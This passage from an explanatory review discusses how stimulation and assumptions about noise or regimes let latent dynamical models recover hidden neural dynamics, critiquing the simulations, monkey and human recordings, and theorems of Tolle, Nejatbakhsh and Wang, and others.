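Rollout accuracy needs no ground truth, so it also works on real recordings. But correlation doesn't measure amplitude, so a predicted response with the right shape and half the right amplitude still scores 1. Rollout accuracy also fails over long rollouts of chaotic systems, as the step-by-step scores did on the Lorenz system.

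On the Van der Pol oscillator, another system with a repeating loop, the two open-loop scores agreed closely. The nonlinear models averaged 0.94 for rollout and 0.93 for latent accuracy, compared with 0.58 and 0.55 for the linear ones.

### Three explanations of a decision

Neuroscientists disagree about how a circuit accumulates evidence for a choice. In a point attractor, activity decays to a single resting state, so any lasting signal must come from the inputs. A line attractor keeps a running total of the evidence. A bistable well pushes the state toward one of two choices. These systems can produce indistinguishable trajectories, so fitting a model to a passive recording may not reveal which one the circuit uses.

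Tolle and colleagues simulated all three with two latent variables, ten observations and 40 training trials, and stimulated them at random times. The first variable of the bistable system follows

dz₁/dt = −0.6z₁³ + 2z₁ + 0.1

The two-well system has stable points near −1.80 and 1.85 and an unstable one near −0.05. The linear models recovered the point and line attractors but merged the two wells into a single resting state. The nonlinear models recovered all three systems.

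This is good evidence that a flexible model can separate the three explanations when someone stimulates the circuit. It is less clear that the clamps helped by removing the kind of ambiguity the theorems describe. Recovering the hidden state up to an affine map requires no stimulation, and no affine map turns two wells into one. An unlimited passive recording that met the theorem's conditions should therefore be enough to tell the systems apart.

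A more likely explanation is coverage of the state space. The theorem relies on Gaussian noise, which eventually carries the state everywhere, but the noise in this simulation is so weak that the state would practically never cross between the wells without stimulation. Stimulation moves the state into regions that no realistic passive recording would contain. Nejatbakhsh and Wang offer this as the intuition for their method, and Tolle and colleagues acknowledge that identification holds only in regions the training trajectories visit.

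The test also leaves out unmeasured inputs, the hardest part of the original dispute. Such inputs could make a real point attractor behave like the other circuits, but the simulated circuits receive only the known pulses. The theorems assume that all inputs are known, apart from random noise.

In an earlier comparison, closer to the false line attractors of the previous section, Nejatbakhsh and Wang simulated two types of working-memory circuit, one with low-rank connections and one that passes activity forward like the chain. Their model recovered the latent states and the connections when the data included stimulation. An ordinary state-space model fitted to the same data did worse, so how the model treated the stimulation mattered as well as the data.

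### How to stimulate

The bistable system was also used to test stimulation protocols. Increasing the pulse rate from zero to 0.75 per second (about 600 pulses in the whole training set) raised latent accuracy from near chance to near its maximum. Across all these models, rollout accuracy stayed close to latent accuracy, but reconstruction accuracy was near its maximum even for models that failed to recover the latent state.

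The low score without pulses exaggerates the weakness of passive data, because every test trial contained stimulation and a model trained without pulses could not have learned their effects. Passive data also do not determine the rotation of the latent state, and latent accuracy penalizes rotation. A fairer test of the passive models would have used unstimulated trials and an affine alignment.

With the expected number of pulses held constant, varying their amplitude improved latent accuracy by 1.86 standard deviations, and varying their timing improved it by 0.71. The effect of amplitude makes sense here because, within each constant-amplitude run, every pulse on a given channel had the same size and sign, so every clamp of z₁ placed the state on the same side of the unstable point. Varied amplitudes start the system from many places in both wells. The same trends appeared in the point and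 line attractors, where this explanation doesn't apply.

Rajendran and colleagues prove that diverse control signals across several environments are enough to identify a linear Gaussian system. *Designing optimal perturbation inputs for system identification in neuroscience* shows that passive estimation fails for dynamics that are barely excited during the recording, and that inputs that excite the state reduce the error in the estimated matrix A.

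For one latent variable with a known input, the variance of that error is roughly the noise variance divided by the product of the recording length and the state's variance. Stimulation that makes the state's variance ten times larger therefore reduces the error's variance about as much as recording for ten times as long.

### Stimulating monkey and human brains

Tolle and colleagues then fitted their models to recordings from 96 electrodes in a monkey's prefrontal cortex, 12 of which also delivered stimulation. The data contained 685 trials with stimulation and 686 without, pooled from 14 sessions. The nonlinear model reconstructed both kinds of trial better than the linear one. In rollouts, its advantage was largest on stimulated trials, which suggests that nonlinear dynamics matter most for predicting how the circuit responds to a disturbance.

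The human data came from one person with epilepsy, with 99 recording channels, 50 stimulation sites and 423 single-pulse trials. For new trials at familiar sites, the linear and nonlinear models reconstructed the activity equally well, but the nonlinear model produced better rollouts.

The researchers also withheld one site in the hippocampus entirely. The model had no learned column of B for that site, so a small network predicted it from the site's coordinates. Rollout accuracy was 0.71 for the nonlinear model and 0.37 for the linear one.

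This prediction is encouraging, but the identifiability theorem doesn't cover inputs that never occurred in training. The nearest trained site was only 3.5 millimeters away, so repeating the average response to that site might also have predicted the held-out trials well and would be a useful baseline. Tolle and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept.

The fitted B matrices give a partial check on whether either model found the hidden system, which good rollouts do not show. In the monkey model, for 93% of the pairs of latent variables, at least one channel drove exactly one of the two. In the human model, which has 25 latent variables, this was true of only 44% of pairs. Most pairs in the human model could therefore be mixed even if every other assumption held, so it is unsafe to interpret its variables one by one. Both percentages depend on the model having correctly learned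 which variables each channel drives.

### Recovery without interventions

Two other theorems obtain similar guarantees from passive data, by assuming more about the noise or the dynamics.

González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning Performs Non-Linear System Identification*, train an encoder without any readout. The model predicts the next latent state, and training rewards it when the prediction is closer to the actual next state than to states from other times. They assume that the true readout is injective and the observations noiseless, that the latent noise is Gaussian with a constant covariance, and that f is bijective, meaning every state has exactly one predecessor under f. With unlimited data and a perfect optimum, the latent state is correct up to an affine map, and the learned dynamics are f in the new coordinates:

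f̂(x) = L f(L⁻¹(x − b)) + b

Here L and b are the matrix and constant of the affine map. Their experiment on the Lorenz system shows that practice can fall far short of this. The recovered latent states had an R² of 94%, and so did the learned dynamics f̂ when compared with the true rule after alignment. Yet they report that the learned dynamics did not meaningfully outperform an identity model, which predicts that the state never changes.

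A model can score high on predicting the next state because the state changes little in one step. Suppose the true state moves around a circle by 5 degrees per step. The identity model, which predicts that the state stays where it is, has an R² of 0.992 for the next state but 0 for the change in state. Scoring the change, as Zang and colleagues did for the gates of a neuron, avoids this problem.

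*Identifying Latent State Transitions in Non-Linear Dynamical Systems* (Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues, 2025; the published version of their 2024 paper) relies on noise that differs between conditions, or regimes. For example, a researcher might film a cart balancing a pole in many different winds. Each latent variable must have its own noise source, independent of the others within a regime. Given the previous state, different noise values must lead to different next states. If the regimes differ enough, the data determine the states and the transition rule, except for the order of the variables and an invertible function applied separately to each one.

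The version of the theorem for separate regimes requires at least 2K + 1 regimes for K latent variables. The simulated cart has four latent variables, so it would need nine regimes, but the experiment used only six, which differed in gravity. The model's states still had an average correlation of 0.95 with the true ones. The model also predicted better than its competitors on motion-capture data from a single walker, which had only one regime. Because the model can perform well when the theorem's assumptions are not met, accurate prediction does not confirm that the theorem applies.

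Switching between several regimes, each with its own dynamics, can also provide the information needed to narrow down the hidden system. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves that such systems can be recovered up to an affine transformation when the regimes are sufficiently distinct.

| Source of information | Main result | Alignment that suits it |
|---|---|---|
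| Gaussian latent noise of constant size | Tolle and colleagues, González Laiz and colleagues | Any affine map |
| Noise that differs enough between regimes | Hızlı and colleagues | One-to-one matching, with an invertible curve per variable |
| Clamps that separate every pair of variables | Tolle and colleagues | One-to-one matching, with a scale and a shift per variable |

### Where the guarantees stop

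All these theorems apply to models that fit the distribution of the data exactly. A trained model fits a finite sample approximately, and models that fit almost equally well can have very different dynamics. The two-neuron chain and its student have different distributions, so enough data would distinguish them in principle. But separating correlations of 0.49 and 0.51 by two standard errors would take more than 5,000 independent pairs of measurements.

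The theorems also assume that the true system belongs to the model class, which requires its readout to be injective. A recording of a few neurons may not meet this requirement. In the chain, one recorded neuron cannot determine two latent variables at a single moment. González Laiz and colleagues suggest combining the current observation with earlier ones, as DSA does. The fitted model's readout must also be injective, but Tolle and colleagues train networks as readouts without enforcing this.

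The assumption most specific to interventions is the clamp itself. An electrical pulse may add to a circuit's activity instead of replacing it. Tolle and colleagues simulated intermediate cases by setting the driven variable to

stimulation + (1 − α) × the value it would have had anyway

Suppose the stimulation is 2 and the undisturbed value is 1.2. A perfect clamp (α = 1) gives 2, a purely additive pulse (α = 0) gives 3.2, and α = 0.67 gives about 2.4. On the bistable system, the model's latent accuracy was 0.98 with a perfect clamp, declined gradually as α decreased, and was poor for additive pulses.

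They also tried a more flexible model that could represent every value of α. Although its model class always contained the true system, it never recovered the latent states as well as the clamp model did under perfect clamps. Being able to represent every kind of stimulation therefore did not make up for lacking a good clamp and a model that uses it.

Theory suggests that soft interventions, which change how a variable responds to its causes, reveal less about the hidden system than hard interventions, which cut the variable off from its causes. In a related setting, *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) proves that sufficiently diverse hard interventions determine the latent variables up to order and scale. Soft interventions leave each variable mixed with the variables that directly or indirectly influence it. For instance, if z₂ influences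 z₁, a model could still use z₁ + z₂ in place of z₁.

Tolle and colleagues suggest that silencing neurons with light, or controlling a cell with a dynamic clamp that computes the injected current from the cell's voltage, may come close to a hard intervention. But both techniques act on neurons, and a latent variable is usually a pattern across many neurons, so fixing one neuron's activity does not fix the pattern. Nejatbakhsh and Wang list interventions on neurons, rather than on latent variables, as future work.
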